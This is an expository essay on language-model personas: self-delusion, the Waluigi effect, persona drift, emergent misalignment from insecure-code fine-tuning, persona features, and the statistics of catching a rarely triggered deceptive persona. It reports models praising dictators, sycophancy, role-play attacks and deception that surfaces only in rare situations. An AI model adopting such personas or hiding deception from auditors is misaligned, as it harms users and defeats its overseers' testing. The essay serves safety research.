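*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that the feedback loop is a mistake whenever the right action depends on facts the model doesn't know. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every box it has seen opened contained one. The paper calls this self-delusion.

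The same thing can happen when a language model answers a question. Suppose someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model assigns equal probability to four years. The speaker whose text it is continuing may be an expert, with a weight of 0.3, or someone guessing, with a weight of 0.7. An expert names a year outright 90 percent of the time, and 95 percent of those answers are right. A guesser names one 20 percent of the time and is right one time in four. The program randomly draws "It opened in 1897." By Bayes' rule, that draw alone raises the weight of "expert" to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and the probability that the bridge opened in 1897 from 0.25 to 0.71.

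If a person had written that sentence, both changes would be right. Under these assumptions, 71 percent of people's outright answers are correct, so a good imitation should continue as confidently as someone who probably knows. But the user wants to know about the bridge, and the answer still has a 25 percent chance of being right. If the model then states how sure it is, or reasons from the date, it will be far too confident.

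Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat a system's own actions as interventions, which they write as do(a). Let θ be the hidden fact, a the system's action and o what it observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action. The system still learns from the consequences of what it did. In the bridge example, the weight of "expert" stays at 0.3 and the probability of 1897 at 0.25 until a user or a document supplies some evidence.

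A simulation with five slot machines shows how much this term can matter. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If an imitator plays machine 3 and counts its own choice as evidence, that choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by six. A failure to pay divides those odds by only three, so they double even when machine 3 pays nothing. In three runs of twenty rounds each, this imitator settled on the wrong machine twice. An imitator that used the second formula was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

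Whether a model should treat its own words as evidence depends on whether those words cause the fact they describe. If a model states the date a bridge opened, its sentence isn't evidence about the date, because the bridge opened before the model wrote anything. A fictional character's temper may not exist until the text describes it, and in that case the description determines it. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that when an action comes first and causes a hidden fact, choosing the action determines the fact. A model that has drifted into a pirate's voice can therefore reasonably treat that voice as established, but it has no such reason to trust a date it drew at random.

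Ortega and colleagues train a system to make this distinction by letting it act first, then having an expert who knows the hidden facts show what they would have done at that point. Recorded text can't provide these demonstrations because it shows how writers continued after their own words, not after the model's. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and they expect the error to be small when the conversation itself reveals the hidden facts.

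A model would also need to tell its own words from other people's. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models can do this to some extent. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read all the answers. Each model made more confident predictions when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest at around 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show it.

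Recognising its own text makes a model more certain of what comes next, but the experiment doesn't show that the model discounts guesses because they are its own, which is the correction Ortega and colleagues recommend. Post-training may instead reduce how much a model's choices vary by chance. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the post-trained version kept choosing the same few foods, while the base version varied much more. The same was true of sports, philosophers and five other subjects.

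### The Waluigi claim

In March 2023, Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that this kind of feedback has a preferred direction. The effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games, is that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a formal mechanism for this. Nardo also made a stronger claim about conversations, that well-behaved personas tend to collapse into their opposites and then stay that way. The forum post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* calls this the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture.

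Nardo's example is a character called Bob, who says in the prompt that croissants are terrible. Bob may mean it, or he may secretly love croissants and live under a regime that forbids them. The sincere Bob would never praise a croissant. The secret lover usually condemns them too, but occasionally praises them. A single word of praise therefore rules out the sincere Bob permanently, while the secret lover remains possible however often Bob condemns croissants. Nardo concluded that the collapse into the secret lover becomes more certain the longer a conversation lasts.

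That conclusion doesn't follow if the model updates exactly. Suppose the two Bobs start with equal weight, and the one who secretly loves croissants praises them in one reply out of five.

| Replies so far | Weight of the secret lover if there has been no praise | Chance of praise in the next reply | Share of conversations that already contain praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.9% | 34% |
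| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 49% |

Every reply without praise is evidence for the sincere Bob, so the chance of a slip keeps shrinking, and half of all conversations never contain a slip. Nardo is right that the secret lover's weight can jump to one in a single reply but can only fall gradually. The many small decreases exactly balance the few large jumps, so his average weight across conversations stays at 0.5, as the martingale property requires.

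Collapse would be the usual outcome only if the model departed from exact updating over fixed characters. It might, for example, add up small pieces of evidence badly. If replies without praise didn't lower the secret lover's weight at all, every reply would have a 10 percent chance of a slip, and more than 99 percent of conversations would contain one within 50 replies.

A limited context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, has a similar effect. If the model could read only the prompt and the last ten replies, the secret lover's weight would never fall below about 0.1, and a slip would come after another 52 replies on average. But the secret lover might not stay. He praises croissants in only one reply out of five, so a run of ten replies without praise would occur after about 42 replies on average, and the model could then no longer read the slip. The collapse would be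 permanent only if the character kept misbehaving after his first slip.

Characters who change partway through could also produce a trend, even if the model makes no errors. One hypothesis might describe a man who is loyal for twenty replies and then joins a rebellion. The weight of that hypothesis doesn't drift on average, but the behaviour it predicts does. If stories contain more hidden traitors than reformed villains, a perfect predictor will write more betrayals as a conversation goes on.

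Nardo later accepted much of this in the discussion of the essay and agreed that the transitions aren't inevitable. In the revised version, a limited context window favours personas that a short stretch of text can establish, which tends to help the badly behaved ones. But a well-behaved persona can also end up in other lasting states, such as repeating one word endlessly.

Nardo's original evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which turned rude or rebellious in several widely shared conversations and did not become polite again in any of them. Those examples came from a list of the chatbot's bad behaviour, which would probably leave out conversations where it recovered.

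Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested more systematically whether behaviour persists. They ran conversations with three open models and recorded whether each reply contained a false answer, a refusal or sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user for its own sake. They added the probability that a behaviour appears in a reply if it appeared in the previous one to the probability that it is absent if it was absent from the previous one. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the model never changes. The average was 1.31.

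Bad behaviour was only somewhat persistent. After a false answer to a trivia question, the next answer was also false 44 percent of the time. After agreeing with a user's wrong answer, models did so again only 25 percent of the time. Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, at about 90 percent, but developers want models to refuse harmful requests. The persistence of bad behaviour may also be partly an artefact. The researchers had put similar questions next to each other, and a model that gets one question wrong will often get a similar one wrong regardless of its previous reply. When they shuffled the questions, the effect largely disappeared, which they attribute to the loss of a coherent topic.

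Conversations between two models tend to end in recurring states, but these states aren't opposites of a well-behaved persona. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, over 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. In their own experiment, models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Pairs of identical models started out alike and ended with a style characteristic of that model, even when neither had a side to defend. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners more than they influenced it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. These shifts may occur because small biases build up as each model reads and amplifies the other's output, or because a debate calls for different behaviour near its end.

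### Measured drift

*The Assistant Axis* tracked personas through the network's internal activity instead of the text. For Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers took the average activity when the model answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played other characters. This gives a direction, and a reply's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual Assistant persona. They then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

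The models drifted in conversations about therapy and about the nature of AI, but much less in coding and writing help. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them close to the Assistant. The models moved away from it when users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed them to describe their own experience. The content of the latest user message predicted a reply's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted how far the position had changed since the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

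The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, the model drifts mostly in reaction to the user, not because its own words keep the drift going. This drift is also consistent with the martingale property, since a run of unusual messages is new evidence from outside. The model's words could still matter indirectly, because users respond to them.

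Drifting away from the Assistant persona made harmful behaviour more likely but didn't guarantee it. Qwen was assigned one of 275 roles, answered an innocuous question, and then received a harmful request. When its first reply was close to the Assistant, it very rarely went on to give a harmful answer. Among replies farther away, the likelihood of a harmful answer depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally distant from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

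To reduce drift, the researchers set a minimum for the Assistant component of the network's activity, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the Assistant direction, and τ is the minimum. The formula changes nothing if the component h · v is above τ. If the component is 3 below τ, the formula adds 3 × v to raise it to τ. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

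Another explanation for drift is that the opening instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The proposed reason was that the network's attention to those instructions fades as other text accumulates, which would make drift worse in longer conversations.

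Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found a different pattern in 57 real work sessions with coding agents, some more than a thousand user turns long. In a form of fork test, they copied the conversation at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, which left the original session undisturbed. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. In one example, the model chose Python after the real session, but after the filler it said it had no preferences.

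The shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the shift didn't depend on one particular history. Replacing a long history with a summary, as coding tools often do to save space, made almost no difference. A reminder of about 78 tokens, which told the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and included a sample answer format, restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested.

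The size of the shift is uncertain. In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3, as scored by another model. But when five different models scored the sessions, they disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. Newer models also vary. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Fable 5.1 in between. The models generally kept describing themselves as AI assistants, but their tone and their willingness to state preferences changed. This is a much smaller change than a different persona replacing the assistant.

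### An answer that contradicts itself

When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes, then no, then yes again, which shows a persona failing to settle within a few lines. Marks and colleagues say that several other assistants have made similar reversals. They prefer the explanation that the network has incompatible expectations about the Assistant, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. The other explanation they consider is that a strong bias toward "No" after simple arithmetic questions overrides the character, so the network isn't portraying a plausible speaker at that point.

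Exact averaging over consistent speakers can't explain the answer. The model's reasoning has already confirmed the sum by the time the model writes "No". Any consistent speaker would almost certainly say "yes" at that point, so a weighted average of such speakers would too. The network must be giving weight to speakers who contradict themselves, combining its expectations badly, or treating the reasoning as something other than the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat their reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour.

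The correction also shows that a model doesn't always stick with a wrong word. If it had treated its own "No" as strong evidence, it would have gone on to justify it, but the arithmetic led it to correct itself within a sentence. In the bridge example, the model had no independent knowledge that could correct its guess.

Changing the speaker could help separate the two readings. If the "No" comes from an expectation that the Assistant treats such questions as tricks, it should become rarer when the model writes a schoolteacher's reply in a story. A bias in the network itself should appear whoever is speaking.

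## Whether fine-tuning reweights personas or replaces them

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Drift within a conversation leaves the parameters unchanged and ends when the conversation does. If the model already has a range of personas, fine-tuning might only change how much weight each one gets. It might also alter the personas themselves, or add habits that belong to none of them.

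### Training examples as evidence

*The persona selection model* discusses a strict version of the first possibility under the name "fine-tuning = conditioning". Training the model to answer y to an input x multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to y:

new P(h) ∝ old P(h) × P(y | x, h)

Reweighting applies Bayes' rule to a training example instead of a line of conversation. If a developer fine-tunes the model with personas A and B on one dialogue in which the assistant answers "no", A's weight falls from 0.7 to about 0.21, and the probability of "yes" at the start of every new conversation falls from 0.66 to 0.265. After three such dialogues, B has 99.7 percent of the weight.

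Training can change a network more than this update allows. B says "no" nine times in ten, so no weighting of A and B can raise the probability of "no" above 0.9. A network trained only on "no" can keep lowering its loss by moving that probability toward 1, and at 0.99 it no longer behaves like any mixture of A and B. Adding a third persona who never says "yes" could still explain this result, so it is evidence against reweighting only if researchers list the candidate personas before training.

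If fine-tuning is conditioning, a prompt that shifts the weights on hypotheses in the same way should have the same effect. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to search for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in small networks trained on random sequences, where the averaging formula holds almost exactly. The method samples hypotheses from the network once, then searches for a prompt that shifts weight toward the useful ones without running the network again. It beat a standard search method on some tasks and lost on others. In these toy cases, the weights were often enough to find a good prompt, but nobody can yet list the hypotheses of a commercial chatbot in this way.

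### Emergent misalignment

The main test of the hypothesis comes from a surprising 2025 result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

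Later work produced the effect more reliably. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* trained small models on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. These models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 69 percent in earlier work. The paper also found the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, and after training only a very small add-on to a model's weights.

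Conditioning is a natural explanation. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is unlikely to be a competent, well-meaning assistant and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. These traits also affect answers about other subjects. *The persona selection model* describes similar results with harmless data. After training on archaic bird names, a model wrote as if it were living in the 19th century and said the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one of the first film when told the year was 1984, when that film is set.

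The same reasoning suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes the request in a training example but keeps the answer. If the user asks for insecure code, an assistant that provides it is following instructions. Suppose a malicious persona writes insecure code half the time without being asked, and a helpful one does so 1 percent of the time. One unrequested example then multiplies the odds that the persona is malicious by 50. If both personas write insecure code 95 percent of the time when asked, a requested example leaves the odds unchanged.

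Betley and colleagues had run a control of this kind, presenting the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. But when Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on both versions, the course version produced, if anything, more misalignment. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for models trained on the version without that framing. A finer measurement agreed with the theory. In 69 percent of groups of test questions, the first training step on the unframed version raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more than the first step on the course version. The difference was only about 7 percent of what the two steps had in common, so intent made a small contribution in this model.

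### What a 20 percent share means

Exact conditioning does not easily explain why only a fifth of the answers are misaligned. If each training example were just 1.01 times as likely under a malicious persona as under the ordinary Assistant, 6,000 examples would raise the odds of the malicious persona by a factor of nearly 10²⁶. If these two personas were the only hypotheses, the model would adopt the malicious one in every conversation.

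Several things could explain the 80 percent of answers that weren't malicious. Training can't separate hypotheses that predict the same insecure code equally well, so a malicious programmer, a careless one and an assistant that is bad only at code would keep their earlier relative weights. Of these, only the malicious programmer would talk about harming people. Malicious people also give ordinary answers to many questions. Finally, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that shrink once the network predicts the examples well, so 6,000 examples don't count as 6,000 independent pieces of evidence.

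A rate of 20 percent could therefore mean that a bad persona speaks in a fixed share of conversations, or that a single altered persona speaks in all of them and sometimes misbehaves. A researcher could distinguish these by asking five unrelated questions in each conversation and checking whether the misaligned answers cluster in the same conversations. The table assumes that each persona's chance of misbehaving is the same for every question.

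| What the model contains | Second answer is bad if the first was | No bad answers in five | Five bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad persona with weight 0.2 that always misbehaves | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| A bad persona with weight 0.4 that misbehaves half the time | 50% | 61% | 1.25% |
| One altered persona that misbehaves one time in five | 20% | 33% | 0.03% |

No published study appears to have made this measurement on emergently misaligned models. The researcher would also have to ask each question alone, because some questions attract bad answers more than others, and vary the order so that neighbouring questions are not always similar. Otherwise, two related questions could both get bad answers for reasons unrelated to which persona is answering.

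Researchers could also replace the model's first answer with a harmless one before asking the second question. If the clustering disappears, the first answer was making the model keep the same persona. Averaging predicts this, because a bad answer is evidence of a bad speaker. Clustering could therefore show that a fine-tuned model draws on several personas, but not that it picked one before it began to write.

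The nearest evidence comes from asking a model the same question in separate conversations. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on six kinds of bad data and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. The version trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65 percent of the questions. The share was lower when they counted only one answer per question, so the model answered some questions harmfully in some runs and harmlessly in others.

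A persona with a constant 10 percent chance of giving a harmful answer would produce the same 65 percent, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. So would a bad persona that appeared in one conversation in ten. The result rules out a model that always treats a given question the same way, but it doesn't show whether a persona that gives one harmful answer will give another in the same conversation.

Differences between questions further complicate the idea of a fixed share. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. When asked for a wish, they averaged 66 and 98 out of 100 for alignment. When a user complained about a husband, they averaged 91 and 94. Overall, 7.5 percent of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent of the secure-code model's. A question about wishes may make a power-hungry speaker more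 likely, or it may just give such a speaker more to talk about. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. At least part of the pattern therefore depends on how the original model processes the question.

### Persona features

If fine-tuning mainly reweights personas, researchers should find the misaligned ones in the network before the fine-tuning begins. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for them in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, and trained it on text from pre-training. They then took these steps:

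1. They measured each feature's average activity on test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. From 2.1 million features, they chose the 1,000 whose activity had risen consistently the most.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
4. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models and checked whether the answers improved.

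The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same pattern of bad behaviour that any single feature produced, so "the evil persona" is at best shorthand for a mixture of traits.

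The toxic feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, though the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. A gradual shift of weight toward a bad persona could produce this pattern, but a feature's activity isn't a probability.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. The reward is a single number, so it conveys very little about a villain's tastes or manner. Some of the resulting models still mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning, or "AntiGPT", a name associated with attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. They seem to have drawn on characters learned in earlier training.

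Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The persona selection model* recounts that adding a vector to the network's activity brings out the corresponding trait, and that both prompts and training data can shift the activity along that vector. Conditioning predicts this overlap because it treats a prompt and a training example as the same kind of evidence. The result doesn't show that prompts and training have equal effects, or that training changes nothing else.

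*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Adding individual features to aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Training on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

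This fits conditioning if a document by someone else is weak evidence about the Assistant. Documents about the Assistant can have a strong effect. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Another possible explanation is that question-and-answer pairs resemble the test more closely than documents do. Researchers could check this by training on the same pairs but attributing the answers to a named character other than the Assistant.

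Nadaf tested more directly whether the personas existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a language model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the network's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences, measured on four unrelated subjects, gave largely overlapping sets of directions in the network's activity. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

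This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the network, with two reservations. First, the original model had already been through instruction training, so the directions might not come from pre-training. Second, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that one can block the spread of misalignment without also blocking the narrow behaviour.

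Misaligned models can also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. If evidence were additive, each of these examples would need to count about fifty times as much as one of the 6,000 insecure ones. The model that recovered on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that recovered on secure code. Its broad behaviour had recovered more fully than its coding habit, which is some evidence against the idea that one bad persona was responsible for both.

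The speed of recovery may depend on the data, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models seemed to recover almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With answers of similar length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Changes that go beyond new weights

Models fine-tuned into harmful behavior don't always describe themselves as harmful, though a malicious persona should presumably have a consistent picture of itself. Weckauff and colleagues showed their six fine-tuned models descriptions of a harmless AI and a harmful one and asked which they resembled. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the harmful description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the harmless one, even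 though the security-advice and legal-advice models were among the most harmful of the six.

The second group also denied being likely to give its own harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to say which of two answers it was more likely to give, it picked its own answer 97 percent of the time if that answer was harmless and 14 percent of the time if it was very harmful. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthened the traits behind harmful answers without changing the traits behind self-description. In an early analysis, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles. But the model could instead have adopted the persona of a saboteur, who would hide flaws in code and also claim to be harmless. Conditioning is consistent with both groups, but it didn't predict which fine-tuning data would produce each one.

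*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of fine-tuned models. The models' rates of misalignment varied so much between categories of question that no single evil persona could describe them. Some answers that had seemed misaligned also no longer counted as such under stricter scoring. For example, a model trained on fiction had started telling stories rather than recommending anything illegal.

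Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray personas. If fine-tuning only changed how much weight the model gives to different Assistants, a model given an explicit role should still play it as before. Costa and Vicente had four models play 100 roles each and answer 30 questions about moral values in every role, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code.

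Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 73 percent afterwards. The models also became less consistent in each role. A measure of how closely repeated answers agreed fell by 75 percent on average, although it also fell by 60 percent after training on secure code. When GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, its highest and lowest answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, in 2 cases after secure code, and in none before fine-tuning.

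General damage doesn't explain this well. None of the models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o got 300 out of 300 table lookups right in the same answer format. The same question could also get a 0 on one occasion and a 4 or 5 on another, which wouldn't happen if a stable, malicious Assistant had leaked into the other roles, although a cartoonish villain would probably give extreme answers. The effect was much smaller with other harmful datasets and gentler training, where differences between roles grew by 4 to 16 percent, and several of those increases were within the margin of error.

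*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides less evidence against reweighting than it seems to. It tested whether changing what a model reads about AI during pre-training could prevent emergent misalignment, and found that it did not. Models that had read extra material about well-behaved AI, or text with discussion of AI filtered out, still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of the study's three harmful datasets. Fine-tuning could have overcome a lower initial weight on bad AI personas. If each example favours a malicious persona by a factor of 1.01, about 700 examples are enough to offset a thousandfold reduction in its initial weight. The malicious persona could also be based on a human villain, whose initial weight this kind of pre-training would not change.

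Pure reweighting is harder to reconcile with the coin-flip experiment described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task by 88 to 1. The 50 variants combined five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and swapped which side of the coin led to which task, so a general preference for "heads" can't explain the pattern.

Almost any speaker who reports a coin flip will report heads about half the time, and so will any weighted average of such speakers. To produce odds of 88 to 1, training would have to favour hypotheses under which the coin isn't fair. These might describe stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or conversations in which users hardly ever ask for help with poisoning people. These hypotheses are about the whole document, so reweighting only hypotheses about the Assistant's character wouldn't produce those odds.

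*The persona selection model* also reports that when a text outside any chat begins as numbered instructions for making anthrax, Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject. Researchers have found internal features in post-trained models that the base models lack. In one study, these made up less than 1 percent of the total. The new features often concern refusals, false statements, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that divide a chat into turns. Their small share doesn't show how much they matter to behaviour, and they could extend the Assistant persona instead of replacing it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah consider "fine-tuning = conditioning" somewhat too strong for the evidence.

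### Why preference training reduces variety

Developers of chatbots usually go beyond training on example answers. They also train the model to earn a high reward, often from a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

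new P(y) ∝ old P(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The factor exp(r/β) multiplies the probability of each answer, much as the likelihood in Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis, so it changes the personas as well as their weights. Suppose a model averages over personas A and B, and the reward makes exp(r/β) three times as large for "yes" as for "no".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.7 | 0.845 |
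| A's probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.964 |
| B's probability of "yes" | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Overall probability of "yes" | 0.66 | 0.853 |

A gains weight because it says "yes" more often, and both personas also become more likely to say it. If the factor is 20 instead of three, the overall probability of "yes" reaches 0.975, higher than A's original 0.9. Even this ideal form of preference training can therefore move a model's probabilities outside the range of its original personas.

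The formula also shows how variety can disappear. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so this happens only if the reward favours some acceptable answers over others. Raters might cause this by preferring answers that sound familiar. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the answer's original probability, training raises every answer's probability to some power above one and rescales. Suppose each answer is a long text that clearly belongs to persona A or B. Squaring the probabilities changes the personas' shares from 70 and 30 percent to about 84 and 16, and raising them to the fourth power gives 97 and 3. As the power increases, the model moves from sampling the personas in proportion to their weights toward always producing the most likely one.

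A weak penalty has a similar effect, even if raters don't care about familiarity. Without any penalty, the model earns the highest reward by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if another scores almost as high. Pre-training has the opposite effect, because it penalises a model that leaves out the less common answers. This could explain why the post-trained Llama in G. and Lindsey's experiment gave less varied answers than its base version.

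Fine-tuning can also reduce variety inside the network. Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activity as it read descriptions of 1,000 roles it was supposed to play. After training on insecure code, the model's activity varied across roles along fewer independent directions than it did in the original model or after training on secure code. The reduction was clearest in the last layers.

Harmless fine-tuning affected the variety of answers less consistently. Training GPT-4o on secure code raised its share of extreme answers from 19 to 48 percent on the moral questionnaire but lowered it slightly, from 30 to 27 percent, on a personality questionnaire. Fine-tuning also made repeated answers in the same role less alike. A model can therefore give a narrower range of answers overall and still be less predictable on a particular question.

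Raising the temperature restores some variety, but it makes mistakes more likely along with lost personas. At temperature 2, odds of a million to one against a word become a thousand to one, whether the word would start a rare persona or is nonsense. More training can also shift a model back, as it did with the insecure-code models. However, those experiments counted misaligned answers, and a model could stop giving them by settling on one harmless persona without regaining the others.

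## What each view implies for detecting deception

A model can pass every test for misaligned answers and still give some weight to a persona that would fail one. Suppose a model gives 99 percent of its weight to an honest persona and 1 percent to a deceptive one. Both write the same text until a particular situation arises, such as a chance to hide a mistake from an auditor. Then the honest persona always tells the truth and the deceptive one always lies.

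### A persona that waits for its occasion

Ordinary conversation gives no evidence about whether the honest or the deceptive persona is speaking. If the deceptive persona has a prior weight of 0.01 and both personas give a text probability p, its posterior weight is 0.01p / (0.01p + 0.99p) = 0.01, however long the text is. Testers will see a lie only if they create a situation in which the deceptive persona would lie.

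If testers create the situation once in each of 300 separate conversations, they still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of missing a deceptive persona with a weight of 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number of conversations needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour is about three divided by its rate, so a persona with a weight of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 conversations.

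Now suppose the occasion recurs 50 times in each conversation. The pattern of lies depends on how the program chooses its persona.

| How the program chooses | Conversations with at least one lie | Lies in such a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one persona and keeps it | 1% | 50 |
| Averages, with exact updating | 1% | 50 |
| Redraws each time from the original weights | 39.5% | 1.3 on average |

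Exact averaging gives the same pattern as holding one persona because the first answer rules out either the honest or the deceptive persona. The averaged probability of a lie is 0.01 on the first occasion. If the program draws the lie, only the deceptive persona remains and the other 49 lies follow with certainty, whereas drawing the truth rules out the deceptive persona for the rest of the conversation. The third pattern would appear if the program kept losing access to its earlier answers, for example if an agent worked through a long task in 50 separate contexts that didn't include them.

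Testers should therefore count conversations rather than questions. Asking 300 tempting questions in one conversation has a 1 percent chance of exposing the deceptive persona, while asking one question in each of 300 conversations has a 95 percent chance. Forking a single transcript 300 times at the first tempting question works just as well, because each branch samples a persona independently.

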